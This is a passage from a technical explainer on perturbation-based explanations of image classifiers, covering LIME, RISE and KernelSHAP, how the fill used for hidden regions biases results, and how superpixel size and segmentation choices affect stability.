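The first average is the RISE score. For the husky's face it is 0.775, the average over all masks is 0.60, and twice the difference is 0.35, as in the table. With a wide kernel and the same regions, masks and fill, LIME and RISE therefore rank the regions identically in the limit. LIME's scores are easier to read because a region with no influence gets zero.

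Another consequence is that if one score is the sum of two others, its limit explanation is the sum of theirs. To see why the classifier chose husky over wolf, a user can therefore subtract the wolf weights from the husky weights, provided that both explanations use the same regions and the final equations include every region.

One of the simple classifiers was a shape detector, which returns 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is brighter than a threshold and 0 otherwise. With hidden regions set to black, LIME works well when the shape lies inside one superpixel, giving that superpixel a weight of 1 and all the others 0. When the shape crosses p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each of them gets about 1/2^(p−1). Two superpixels get about 0.5 each, even if one contains only a sliver of the shape, and five get about 0.06 each. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on handwritten digits with 1,000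 samples, and the weights matched these predictions. Hiding any one of the five superpixels changes the classifier's output from 1 to 0, so occlusion would give each an effect of 1 even though its LIME weight is low.

For a classifier whose output is a weighted sum of pixel values, the LIME weight of a region is

w_j = Σ λ_u × (x_u − b_u),

where the sum runs over the pixels u in region j, λ_u is the classifier's coefficient for the pixel, x_u is its value in the photo and b_u is its value in the fill. The kernel width drops out. A region that looks like its fill gets a weight near zero however much the classifier depends on it, which matters for the default fill, since the mean colour of a patch of smooth snow is very close to the snow itself.

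The linear case also connects LIME with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline image to the photo. Garreau and Mardaoui replaced a real network with a linear approximation, using the average gradient along the straight path between the photo and the fully filled image. For this approximation, the formula above gives each region the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients scores. If the approximation is good, LIME and Integrated Gradients should pick out the same regions.

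They tested this by comparing the five regions with the highest positive scores under each method, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of regions on both lists by the number on at least one. On 1,000 small images from CIFAR-10, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. On 1,000 larger photos from ImageNet, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. An index of 0.35 means that the lists share two or three of their five regions. Chance would give about 0.05, so the methods agree more than chance would predict, but too little for one to replace the other on a large network. The substitution also fails for classifiers without useful gradients, such as random forests, whose gradient is zero everywhere.

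### KernelSHAP: the same regression with Shapley weights

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, keeps LIME's linear surrogate but replaces the kernel. For a mask that keeps k of d regions, the sample weight is

π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, k) × k × (d − k)],

where C(d, k) is the number of masks that keep exactly k regions. With this kernel, the best-fitting weights are the Shapley values of the regions. These come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members.

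The Shapley value of a region is the average amount by which it raises the class score when the regions are added to an empty image in random order. The three regions of the husky photo can be added in six orders. The face raises the score by 0.55 in the two orders where it comes first, by 0.10 when it follows only the body, by 0.65 when it follows only the snow, and by 0.10 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.34. The body's is 0.29 and the snow's is 0.17.

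These values add up to 0.80, the score of the whole photo (0.90) minus the score with everything hidden (0.10). They must do so because the kernel gives infinite weight to the masks at k = 0 and k = d, which forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on those two masks. LIME doesn't have this constraint, and its equation with equal sample weights predicts a husky probability of 1.01 for the whole photo.

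Shapley values also give zero to a region that never changes the score and equal values to interchangeable regions. They are the only values that meet these conditions, add up to the full difference in score and, for a sum of classifiers, equal the sum of the values for each classifier. Researchers often cite this as a reason to prefer them to LIME, whose kernel width has no comparable justification. These conditions remove the need to choose a kernel width, but users must still choose the regions and fill. The conditions also imply a particular meaning of "local", because KernelSHAP gives almost empty images as much weight as almost complete ones. In a photo with fifty regions, a mask that keeps one region and a mask that hides one each get a weight of 0.02. A mask that keeps 25 regions gets about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, although there are so many such masks that together they still affect the fit.

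Shapley values also don't reveal redundancy. Values of 0.34 for the face and 0.29 for the body could arise whether the two parts are redundant or contribute independently. Computing exact values requires testing every mask, so for a real photo KernelSHAP has to sample masks, as LIME does. Owen values, a variant for grouped regions, use only the orders in which the members of each group are added consecutively.

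### Why two runs can disagree

LIME draws its masks at random, so running it twice on the same photo can give different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues considered it fairly robust to this randomness, because the kernel gives distant samples little weight. But *Green LIME* (2025), which counts more than 1,000 articles that use LIME's full name in the title, abstract or keywords, calls instability the most frequent criticism of the method.

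The noise depends on how well a straight-line equation fits. In the husky example with 100 random masks and equal sample weights, LIME would wrongly rank the body above the face about 8% of the time, compared with about 40% for RISE with the same number of masks. LIME does better because the regression accounts for all the regions at once, while a RISE score for the face also varies with how often the snow and the body happened to be visible.

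Real photos are harder because the weights are smaller. The standard error of a weight is roughly twice the typical error of the surrogate's predictions, divided by the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. If the predictions are typically off by 0.1, 1,000 samples give a standard error of about 0.006. Sixty weights that add up to 0.9 average only 0.015, so LIME could reliably find the strongest regions but still rank many of the others differently from run to run.

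*Inpainting Insights* (2026) measured how much LIME's explanations of photos vary between runs by computing 10 explanations for each of 100 images, with the superpixels fixed and new random masks each time. It used Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement between rankings to 1 for identical rankings. LIME averaged 0.889, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.88 between the rankings from two runs. This agreement is high, but the test covered only the ten superpixels with the largest average weights, where noise has the least effect. Two variants that replace hidden regions with generated content were less stable, at 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G.

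Fixing the superpixels is important in such tests because the LIME package also picks a random seed for the segmentation algorithm unless the user sets one, so the regions may differ between runs. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average rank correlation between pairs of runs that use the same regions, which isolates the noise caused by the random masks.

An average over all regions can still hide the comparison a user cares about, such as whether the snow really ranks above the face. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how far apart the weights of two features are across repeated runs. If they overlap heavily, their order in any one run means little. For LIME, the estimates of this separation changed little with the number of runs, although on one dataset five runs made the features look more distinct than they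 were. The datasets were tables, but the method needs only repeated explanations, so it could also be applied to images.

Researchers have proposed several ways to reduce the noise:

- Choose the samples more carefully. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, reports better stability and a closer local fit for ALIME, which measures closeness with an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input), and for US-LIME, which favours samples on which the classifier is uncertain.
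- Replace random samples with a planned set. *Green LIME* applies the statistical design of experiments, the study of which measurements to take so that a small number of them is as informative as possible.
- Set the number of samples by a test. S-LIME, by Zhou and colleagues (2021), keeps sampling until the choice of features is unlikely to change.
- Set the kernel width by its effect on stability. OptiLIME, by Visani and colleagues (2020), searches for a width that balances stability against fit.

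Much of this work concerns tabular data, and its benefits for photos are less certain. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, sorts the method's problems into locality, fidelity, stability and efficiency, and notes that solving one can worsen another. For example, using more samples improves stability but takes longer.

The review also argues that if a method's explanations vary between runs, some of them must be false. This is true if the runs contradict each other about which region matters more. But an explanation can also be the same on every run and still be wrong. Fixing the random seed makes LIME return identical weights each time, but doesn't reduce their sampling error.

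A planned set of masks can fail in the same way if it is too small. Suppose we explain the husky photo with four masks, one that keeps everything and three that each keep a single region. The set is balanced, since each region is visible in two masks and each pair of regions is visible together in one. The surrogate fits all four scores perfectly and never changes between runs. But its weights are 0.375 for the face, 0.325 for the body and −0.075 for the snow, which makes the snow look like evidence against "husky". In the full table, adding the snow always raises the score. The snow's weight is negative because these four masks cannot separate its effect from the redundancy between the face and the body.

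### Trees instead of straight lines

A linear surrogate cannot represent that redundancy, because it gives the face the same weight whether or not the body is visible. Adding one term that applies only when both are visible raises R² for the husky photo from 0.79 to 0.99. The weights become 0.60 for the face, 0.55 for the body and 0.175 for the snow, with −0.50 for the face and body together. But a photo with 60 superpixels has 1,770 possible pairs, and LIME could not fit a term for each from its default 1,000 samples without further restrictions.

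A decision tree can include the combinations that matter without listing them all. It divides the masks by asking whether a certain region is visible, divides each group again by another region, and predicts the average score of each final group, or leaf. For the husky photo, a tree with four leaves gives:

- face and snow visible: 0.875
- face visible, snow hidden: 0.675
- face hidden, body visible: 0.70
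- face and body hidden: 0.15

This tree has an R² of 0.96 and uses four numbers, as many as the linear surrogate. It shows that the body matters a lot when the face is missing. It omits the body when the face is visible, but hiding the body in that case would lower the score by only 0.05.

*LIMEtree* (2020) uses such trees to explain several classes at once. LIME fits a separate equation for each class, and these explanations can be hard to combine because they may give competing or contradictory evidence. In LIMEtree, each leaf holds a score for every class being explained. One tree could therefore give the husky, wolf and malamute scores under the same conditions, and a user could follow its branches to see which regions, when hidden, change the prediction from husky to wolf.

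A decision tree with a separate leaf for every mask reproduces the classifier's scores on those masks exactly, which no linear surrogate can do for the husky photo. Such a tree needs eight leaves for three regions but 1,024 for ten, so for most photos the user has to accept a smaller tree and some error.

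## What to put in place of a hidden region

A text classifier still works on a sentence with a word deleted, but most image classifiers cannot process a photo with a hole in it. Occlusion, RISE and LIME therefore all rely on a fill, which exposes them to an objection in three steps:

1. The fill is itself visible content, so it can count as evidence for or against a class.
2. The altered photo may look like nothing in the classifier's training data, which can make its output erratic.
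3. A change in the class score therefore mixes the loss of the region with the effect of the fill, but the explanation credits all of it to the region.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias.

### How the fill changes predictions and explanations

Jain and colleagues blacked out 16-pixel squares in 10,000 ImageNet photos and ran them through ResNet-50, a convolutional network. As more squares went black, the predictions became concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network classified one photo of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, which a picture covered in scattered black squares can resemble. With a quarter of the image hidden, the predicted classes were largely unrelated to the original ones. Filling the squares with the mean colour of the dataset, a random colour or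 random noise gave similar results.

The fill can also change an explanation. *LIMEtree* tests this with Inception v3, another convolutional network, on a photo of a husky divided into 11 superpixels. The network labelled the whole photo "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 0.83. Filling all but one of the superpixels with their own mean colours lowered that probability only to 0.77. Filling them with black lowered it to 0.09 and made "Siberian husky" the top prediction, at 0.59.

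The LIME weights changed too. With mean colour, the two strongest superpixels had weights of 0.409 and 0.326. With black, the same two had weights of 0.299 and 0.332, which reversed their order. Both explanations used the same random masks, so sampling noise cannot account for the change.

Jain and colleagues found a much larger effect when they ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight fill colours, including black, white, red and blue. They compared the lists of most important squares for each pair of colours, and the lists agreed little more than random ones would. Some of that disagreement may be sampling noise, because LIME estimated weights for 196 squares from only 1,000 masks.

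### Unfamiliar images

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) give an example in which the fill seems to matter more than the object. A ResNet-50 gave a photo of a freight car a class score of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the score to 0.391. Greying out superpixels in the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. An explanation based on these scores would rank the background as far more important than the car.

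The drop was smaller when Agarwal and Nguyen filled the same regions with realistic generated content, which suggests that the grey patches caused part of it. The drop might also mean that the network needs the background.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a similar effect across many photos. ResNet-50 lost accuracy faster when they hid small squares at random than when they hid the most important squares first. If accuracy depended only on what was missing, hiding the most important squares first should have reduced it faster. Their explanation is that the important squares lie close together and form one compact hole, while random squares form a maze-like pattern.

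Another way to test whether unfamiliarity is the cause is to train the classifier on altered images. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on photos with half of their squares blacked out, and its predictions became much more stable when they hid squares in new photos. This is good evidence for the second step of the objection. Retraining is less useful as a remedy, because the retrained network is a different classifier and may depend on different parts of the photo.

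The problem probably affects LIME and RISE more than occlusion with one compact region. Those two methods typically hide about half of the photo in scattered pieces, and Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large squares than with small ones.

### What each fill estimates

Covert and colleagues consider a region removed only if the output depends solely on the visible pixels. Blurring fails this test because the blurred patch is made from the hidden pixels. Filling a superpixel with its mean colour, LIME's default for images, fails for the same reason.

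The table applies their account to the common fills.

| Fill | What the score of the altered image estimates | Uses the hidden pixels? |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or another fixed colour | The score with a patch of that colour in the photo | No |
| Mean colour of the region | The score with the region's colour kept and its texture lost | Yes |
| Blur | The score with the coarse layout kept and fine detail lost | Yes |
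| Random noise | The score with a patch of meaningless texture | No |
| Content from other photos, averaged | The average score when the region has nothing to do with its surroundings | No |
| One generated fill | The score for one plausible completion of the photo | No |
| Many generated fills, averaged | The expected score given only the visible pixels | No |

Covert and colleagues argue that only the last of these is consistent with the rules of probability. If x_S is the visible part of the photo, the score with the rest missing should be

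F(x_S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ],

which is the average class score over all images X that share the visible part, weighted by how likely each one is. The reasoning is that if f is the probability of "husky" given the whole image, then its probability given part of the image must be an average over what the rest might contain. Nobody can compute this average exactly for photos, so generated fills are an attempt to approximate it.

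Fills computed from the hidden pixels, such as blur, can leave a lot of evidence in place. Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 whole photos, and the average class score was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for a random guess among ImageNet's classes. Covert and colleagues note that blur cannot remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. An importance map made with blur will therefore understate the importance of regions that the classifier recognises by their colour or overall shape.

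Mean colour has a similar weakness, since it barely changes a smooth patch such as snow. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compares mean colour with six fixed colours and with a random colour for each superpixel, measuring how far the class score moves as more superpixels are hidden. Mean colour moved the score least, and the gap grew as the superpixels became smaller and more uniform. Some of the larger movement under the other fills may come from the fill colours themselves rather than the loss of the hidden content, but a photo is still recognisable when hundreds of small superpixels are each replaced by their mean colour.

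### The outline of the hole

Even a fill that contains nothing of the region can reveal what was there, because a hole cut exactly around a bird is shaped like a bird. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the birds out of 1,000 photos, filled the holes in four ways and gave the results to an Inception-v3 classifier:

| Photo | Correctly classified |
|---|---|
| Original | 92.3% |
| Bird blurred | 26.4% |
| Bird replaced with grey | 13.3% |
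| Bird replaced with generated background | 8.9% |
| Bird replaced with noise | 4.4% |

The table does not reliably rank how well each fill removes the bird, although Agarwal and Nguyen do conclude that generated content removes more than grey or blur. Noise has the lowest accuracy even though it leaves the bird's outline visible. It probably pushes the classifier towards unrelated classes as well as removing evidence, so low accuracy alone does not show that a fill is neutral. Some of the correct answers may also come from the real background.

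In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) used LIME and a simpler method to pick important superpixels in 500 ImageNet photos, then hid them and measured the drop in a ResNet-50's class logit. Hiding random areas of the same size lowered the logit more. The outline of the hidden superpixels may explain this odd result.

Kenny and colleagues suggest that hiding a superpixel preserves an object's shape because superpixels follow the edges of objects, while the random areas they used had smoother outlines that broke the shape up. They did not test this directly, but it fits their finding that the same superpixels did better than random areas when they kept the chosen area and hid everything else. Redundant evidence could explain why hiding any small area had little effect, but not why hiding random areas had more effect than hiding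 superpixels.

Retraining on photos with holes does not solve this problem, according to Balasubramanian and Feizi, because the network can still learn from the shape of the hole.

### Filling the hole with generated content

An inpainter is a generative model that fills a hole in an image with content to match its surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen added one called DeepFill to three existing methods: the sliding square, LIME and a version of Fong and Vedaldi's mask search. They changed nothing else in the sliding-square and LIME procedures. On photos from ImageNet and the scene collection Places365, the new versions matched or beat the originals on three common benchmarks and were less sensitive to their settings.

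An inpainter does not guarantee realistic images, though. DeepFill learned to replace an object using the background around it. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept the bird in a photo and used DeepFill to generate the background, the result contained feathers and beaks. LIME's masks often create this situation because they hide so much of the photo at once.

*Inpainting Insights* measures how realistic LIME's altered images are under different fills. It uses the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two sets of images by their activations in a late layer of an Inception network, with lower values for more similar sets. The comparison used 10,000 real photos and 50,000 altered ones for each method:

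| Method | Fill | Distance from real photos | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Mean colour of each superpixel | 30.5 | 4.4 seconds |
| LIME-G | DeepFill | 56.5 | About 9 seconds |
| LILI | LaMa, a newer inpainter | 6.7 | About 12 seconds |

By this measure, images filled in by DeepFill were less realistic than images filled with the mean colour. LaMa's were far more realistic than either, so the quality of the inpainter matters a great deal.

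The clearest example in *Inpainting Insights* is a photo of a band-aid. LILI ranked the band-aid first, but LIME did not with any of eight fixed rules for colouring hidden regions, including black, the mean colour of the whole photo and the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels. The difference was smaller in a test on 100 photos, which cropped each photo to the rectangle around its highest-scoring regions and compared the rectangle's area with the crop's class score. LILI's best setting improved that ratio by about 17% on average, a modest gain for nearly three times the computation. LILI was also somewhat less stable between runs. One likely reason is that the inpainter fills the same superpixel differently depending on which others are hidden.

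Realistic fills can also restore the object they are meant to hide. In a photo with three rose hips, the superpixels missed thin slivers at the edges of the fruit, and LaMa used these to paint the rose hips back in. LILI therefore extends each hole a few pixels beyond the superpixel. In this photo, an extension of eight pixels removed the fruit, and the class score dropped sharply. But the extended holes overlap neighbouring superpixels, so each weight partly reflects those superpixels too. Over the 100 photos, an extension of three pixels worked better on average than one of eight.

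### Grass in place of snow

Suppose the scores in the husky table came from a grey fill, which gives the snow an occlusion effect of 0.20. If an inpainter replaces the snow with grass instead, and the husky score is 0.87 rather than 0.70, the snow's effect falls to 0.03. The snow then moves from first place to last, provided the face and body keep their effects of 0.10 and 0.05.

The classifier, photo and region are the same in both tests, so the difference of 0.17 comes entirely from the fill. That difference is not necessarily an error caused by the grey fill, because grass also gives the classifier evidence. Both results would make sense if the classifier responds to a natural outdoor setting but is barely affected by whether the ground is white or green. In that case, the two fills correctly show different things: grey shows that the background matters, and grass shows that snow in particular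 hardly does. The grass fill is the better test for a user who wants to know whether the classifier would recognise the dog in summer.

Grass is also only one possible background for a husky. If snow and grass were equally likely given the rest of the photo, and any snow scored 0.90, the average that Covert and colleagues recommend would be (0.90 + 0.87)/2 = 0.885, and the measured effect of the snow would be 0.015. If the inpainter were trained mostly on photos of huskies in snow, it might paint snow every time, and the measured effect would be zero even if the classifier relied heavily on snow.

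The main objection to generated fills is that they replace an arbitrary colour with the assumptions of a second model, which are harder to see. The explanation then depends on both the classifier and what the inpainter learned about which things occur together. LaMa, for example, was trained on photos of places and celebrities' faces.

The problem is worse for parts of an object. Balasubramanian and Feizi note that an inpainter may restore a dog's hidden snout, since a snout is the most likely thing to find there. In the husky photo, an inpainter may well use the visible body to paint another husky face. The score would barely change, and the face would seem not to matter. That result may be right as an estimate of how much the face adds to what the rest of the photo already implies, but it is misleading about whether the classifier uses the face. Occlusion already understates redundant regions,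 and inpainting makes this worse by restoring the evidence that occlusion was supposed to remove.

No single fill avoids all of these problems, but explaining one photo takes little enough computation that a user can repeat it with the same masks and several fills. In the example, the face ranks above the body with either fill, but the snow's rank depends on the fill.

### Classifiers that can leave a region out

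Some networks don't need a fill. A vision transformer cuts the photo into square patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that records the patch's content and position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the hidden patches. ViT-S, a small vision transformer, then usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related class, even with large parts of the photo missing.

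If the tokens for hidden patches are dropped from ViT-S, there is no fill colour for its LIME explanations to vary with. This makes the explanations consistent, but doesn't prove them faithful. ViT-S was also much less affected than ResNet-50 when Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead, so part of the improvement comes from the type of network, although dropping tokens helped further.

A superpixel rarely lines up with the patches, and Jain and colleagues dropped every token that the superpixel touched, which removes more than the superpixel itself. The remaining tokens keep their positions, so the network could in principle still detect the shape of the hole. The method also requires access to the inside of the network, so it doesn't work on classifiers that only return scores.

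Balasubramanian and Feizi developed layer masking, a similar method for convolutional networks. It carries the mask through the network and blocks the hidden area again at each layer. Just inside the edge of the hidden area, it fills in averages of the neighbouring values, because an abrupt edge would trigger the filters that detect edges. With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with half of each photo hidden in random squares, but transformers were more robust.

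*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) corrects the network's output without changing the fill or the network. In one example, a transformer labelled a brain scan "tumor", but blacking out irrelevant parts of the scan changed the label to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. The paper's method, MCal, replaces the logits z of an altered image with Wz + b. It chooses the matrix W and the vector b so that the corrected prediction matches the one for the whole image as often as possible. On medical data, MCal often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining, and it often beat a transformer modified to ignore hidden patches.

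The result suggests that much of the bias is a regular shift towards certain classes, which a simple formula can undo. But Sridhar and colleagues measure bias by how far the mix of predicted classes changes when they hide random patches, and some of that change is legitimate, since "healthy" is a reasonable answer when the patches cover the tumour. They still found the shift when they avoided hiding the central patches, where tumours are most likely to be.

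MCal's training has the same weakness. It rewards the corrected classifier for repeating its original prediction whether or not the evidence for it is still visible, so it could make an important region look less important than it is. MCal also adds many parameters when there are many classes, just over a million for ImageNet's 1,000, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it may then overfit.

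## How the shape and size of regions are chosen

Occlusion and LIME give each region a single score, so dividing a photo differently can change the explanation even when the classifier and the fill stay the same. In the husky photo, the snow has the largest occlusion effect, 0.20, when the face, body and snow are separate regions. If the face and body form one region instead, that region has an effect of 0.70, far above the snow's. A superpixel algorithm might also join white fur to white snow. If it joined the whole body to the snow, the combined region would have an effect of 0.25, and the map would not show how much of that came from the snow.

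Merging regions also changes how well a surrogate fits. With equal sample weights, R² for the husky photo rises from 0.79 with three regions (face, body and snow) to 0.99 with two (dog and snow). Either the face or the body is still enough on its own, but they now share a region, so the surrogate no longer has to represent that redundancy and can no longer show it.

### Small regions and large regions

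Small regions can show more precisely where the evidence lies, but each one has less effect on the class score. In *Explain Black-box Image Classifications Using Superpixel-based Interpretation*, Wei, Chang and colleagues hid one superpixel at a time by filling it with colours sampled from the photo. They compared maps of a macaw made with 100, 200, 300 and 400 superpixels. More superpixels gave more detail but also more noise, and they settled on 200. They considered the score changes from hiding single pixels too small to be reliable.

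Large regions are easier to read but can combine parts with different effects. In one of Wei and colleagues' maps, a macaw's long tail supported the label "macaw" while its body counted against it. A single region around the bird would have hidden that difference. In *ExpLIMEable*, Laguna, Heidenreich and colleagues raise the same concern about brain scans, where LIME cannot distinguish between structures that fall within the same superpixel.

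In *SWAG*, Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues discuss this choice in terms of "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. They argue that single pixels are too small for people to make sense of, while the cells of Grad-CAM's coarse grid, often 7 by 7, can be too large to be accurate. LIME and RISE let the user choose the chunk size, but smaller chunks require more queries.

SWAG needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network because it averages the classifier's gradients within each superpixel. Hartley and colleagues could therefore test many sizes with little computation. Adding superpixels improved the deletion score, but beyond 200 to 300 the maps became worse at locating the labelled object. They chose 300 as a compromise. However, how well a map locates the object is only a rough measure of its readability, and a poor measure of its faithfulness when the classifier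 relies on the background.

### Window size and stride

The right size for a sliding window depends on the feature that the classifier uses, which the user usually doesn't know. Suppose a classifier recognises a dog by a patch 40 pixels square, and the class score falls only when the window covers at least half of that patch. A window 16 pixels square covers at most 16% of the patch, so the importance map is blank. A square window must be at least 29 pixels wide to lower the score.

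A 120-pixel window can easily detect the patch but doesn't show precisely where it is. The window covers the whole patch from 81 positions along each axis, and at many of them it also covers nearby parts of the image. If the dog wears a collar, the map may not show whether the collar or the patch matters.

A small window works much better when the classifier needs every part of the patch, because covering any corner lowers the score and the map traces the patch closely. A blank map from a small window can therefore mean either that the classifier ignores the area or that it can classify the image without any one small piece of it. Scanning again with a larger window helps to distinguish these cases, as long as the user keeps the maps separate, since averaging them hides which window size lowered the score.

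The stride, the distance the window moves between positions, also affects whether the window ever covers a whole feature. With a window w pixels wide and a stride of s pixels, some position is certain to cover a whole feature only if the feature is at most w − s + 1 pixels wide. That limit is 57 pixels for the 64-pixel window and 8-pixel stride in Petsiuk and colleagues' comparison, and one pixel for squares that don't overlap. A feature 16 pixels square, placed at random on a grid of 32-pixel squares, would fall entirely inside one square only about 28% of the time. Otherwise two or four squares would share it, and covering any one of them alone might have little effect.

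### How superpixel algorithms divide a photo

Squares ignore the content of a photo, whereas superpixels are meant to follow it. Users of LIME commonly choose among four algorithms:

- Quickshift, LIME's default, treats each pixel as a point with three colour coordinates and two position coordinates. It links each pixel to the nearest one in a denser part of this space, then cuts links longer than a maximum distance. Each group of linked pixels becomes a superpixel. A larger maximum distance, or more smoothing of the density, gives fewer superpixels.
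- SLIC places a chosen number of centres on a regular grid and assigns each pixel to the nearby centre that is closest in colour and position. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats. Users set the approximate number of superpixels directly, and a compactness setting makes their shapes more regular.
- Felzenszwalb's algorithm starts with every pixel as its own region. It merges neighbours when the difference across their border is small compared with the variation inside them. A higher scale setting gives larger regions, but their number also depends on the contrast in the photo.
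- Watershed segmentation treats strong edges as ridges in a landscape and floods the landscape from a set of markers. The pools that meet at the ridges become the superpixels. The number of markers controls the number of superpixels, and a compactness setting makes them more even.

*Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, a guide from the Python image-processing library scikit-image, uses example settings that divide one portrait into 695 superpixels with quickshift, 196 with SLIC, 194 with Felzenszwalb and 256 with watershed. SLIC was set to produce 250, so the number of superpixels can differ from the number specified.

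Quickshift's settings do not carry over well from photo to photo. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) had to search for the right maximum distance separately for each photo. For a photo of a hyena, they needed a distance of 8.7 to get 50 superpixels and 3.6 to get 200.

Regions of very uneven size cause another problem. LIME's default distance between masks depends on how many regions a mask hides, not how many pixels, so hiding a superpixel of sky that covers half the photo counts as much as hiding one that covers an eye. VisuaLIME's *Image Segmentation*, a guide to a Python version of LIME, recommends measuring the distance between the images themselves when using Felzenszwalb's algorithm.

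### More regions, more noise

LIME needs more samples when an image is divided into more regions, because the average weight per region gets smaller. In a simple estimate with 1,000 samples and surrogate predictions that are typically off by 0.2, the standard error of a weight is 2 × 0.2/√1,000 ≈ 0.013. If the weights add up to 0.9, they average 0.018 for 50 regions, which is only slightly more than the standard error, and 0.0045 for 200 regions, which is about a third of it. Reducing the standard error to half the average weight would take about 2,000 samples for 50 regions and 32,000 for 200, because the number needed grows with the square of the number of regions.

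This estimate leaves out LIME's kernel and the loss of precision from estimating many weights at once, which would raise the standard error to about 0.014 for 200 regions. It also assumes that the effect is spread evenly across the regions. If a few regions have most of the effect, LIME may find them even among 200. Finally, it assumes that the surrogate's errors and the total of the weights stay the same however finely the user divides the photo.

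Rashid and colleagues show how that last assumption can fail. They explained the hyena photo with 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels, using 1,000 masks each time. As the number of superpixels increased, the scores of the altered images became more similar, and the weights became small and nearly uniform. With many small regions, almost every mask hides close to half of every part of the photo, so the altered images are all damaged to a similar degree. The noise may then be lower than the simple estimate suggests, but the weights are lower too.

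Garreau and Mardaoui's shape detector, which responds only when the whole shape is visible, is an extreme case. If the shape crosses ten superpixels, a random mask has a 1 in 1,024 chance of keeping all ten, so a default LIME run would contain about one image with the whole shape visible besides the original photo.

Rashid and colleagues propose drawing masks that hide anywhere from almost none to almost all of the image, then adjusting the sample weights so that the regression still estimates the same quantities. On 150 ImageNet photos, this gave a wider range of class scores, more varied superpixel weights and a higher average R². These gains may partly reflect noise. With 200 superpixels, the adjustment gives most masks almost no weight, so the samples together provide about as much information as 125 equally weighted ones. A regression with 200 superpixel weights can fit that few samples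 closely by chance, and noise also makes those weights more varied. But for the hyena, averages of ten runs highlighted the same area with all four segmentations, which would be unlikely if the superpixel weights were mostly noise.

A larger comparison also shows that having enough samples matters. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested over 300 combinations of settings on 1,000 ImageNet photos and three networks. They hid pixels in order of importance and scored explanations by the average class probability when the least important pixels are hidden first, minus the average when the most important are hidden first. With about 49 regions, LIME scored 6.8% with 50 random masks and 24.1% with 400, but only 25.8% with 4,000 or more.

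The shape of the regions made a smaller but clear difference. Replacing a 7 by 7 grid with about 49 SLIC superpixels raised LIME's average score from 15.0% to 17.4% and RISE's from 15.8% to 18.0%. With either kind of region, switching between LIME's and RISE's formulas changed the score by less than one percentage point. When two methods differ in both formula and regions, an improvement in score may therefore come from the regions rather than the formula. Pihlgren and Främling caution that nobody knows whether explanations that score higher on such tests are more useful to people.

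### LIME on scanned documents

Superpixel algorithms group similar colours and textures, which suits photos better than pages of text. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tests LIME on a ResNet-50 trained on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 classes. It explains predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and are often confused by the network. The fill for masked regions is always black, and the number of masks ranges from 100 to 8,000.

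The study compares quickshift and SLIC with regular grids and with boxes that a text-recognition program draws around pieces of text. It also combines the boxes with grids that divide the rest of the page. In the table, consistency measures how well repeated runs agree. Higher numbers are better for every measure except deletion.

| Regions | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
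| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Quickshift did badly despite a seemingly good deletion score. Its insertion score was almost the same, so restoring the top-ranked regions first gave a barely higher class score than removing them first. This suggests that the ranking carried little information.

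The number of regions probably explains much of the difference in consistency, as the noise estimate would predict. The most consistent regions were the 16 cells of a plain grid, which ignores the structure of the page, and adding a fine grid to the text boxes made them less consistent than SLIC. The study, however, attributes the consistency of text boxes largely to their fit with the page's structure.

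Text boxes have a high insertion score, but some of that advantage may come from avoiding a large black fill. Adding the rest of the page as a single region cut the score from 0.764 to 0.179, although the boxes were unchanged. With text boxes alone, the method probably never blacks out the paper around them, so the altered pages still look like documents.

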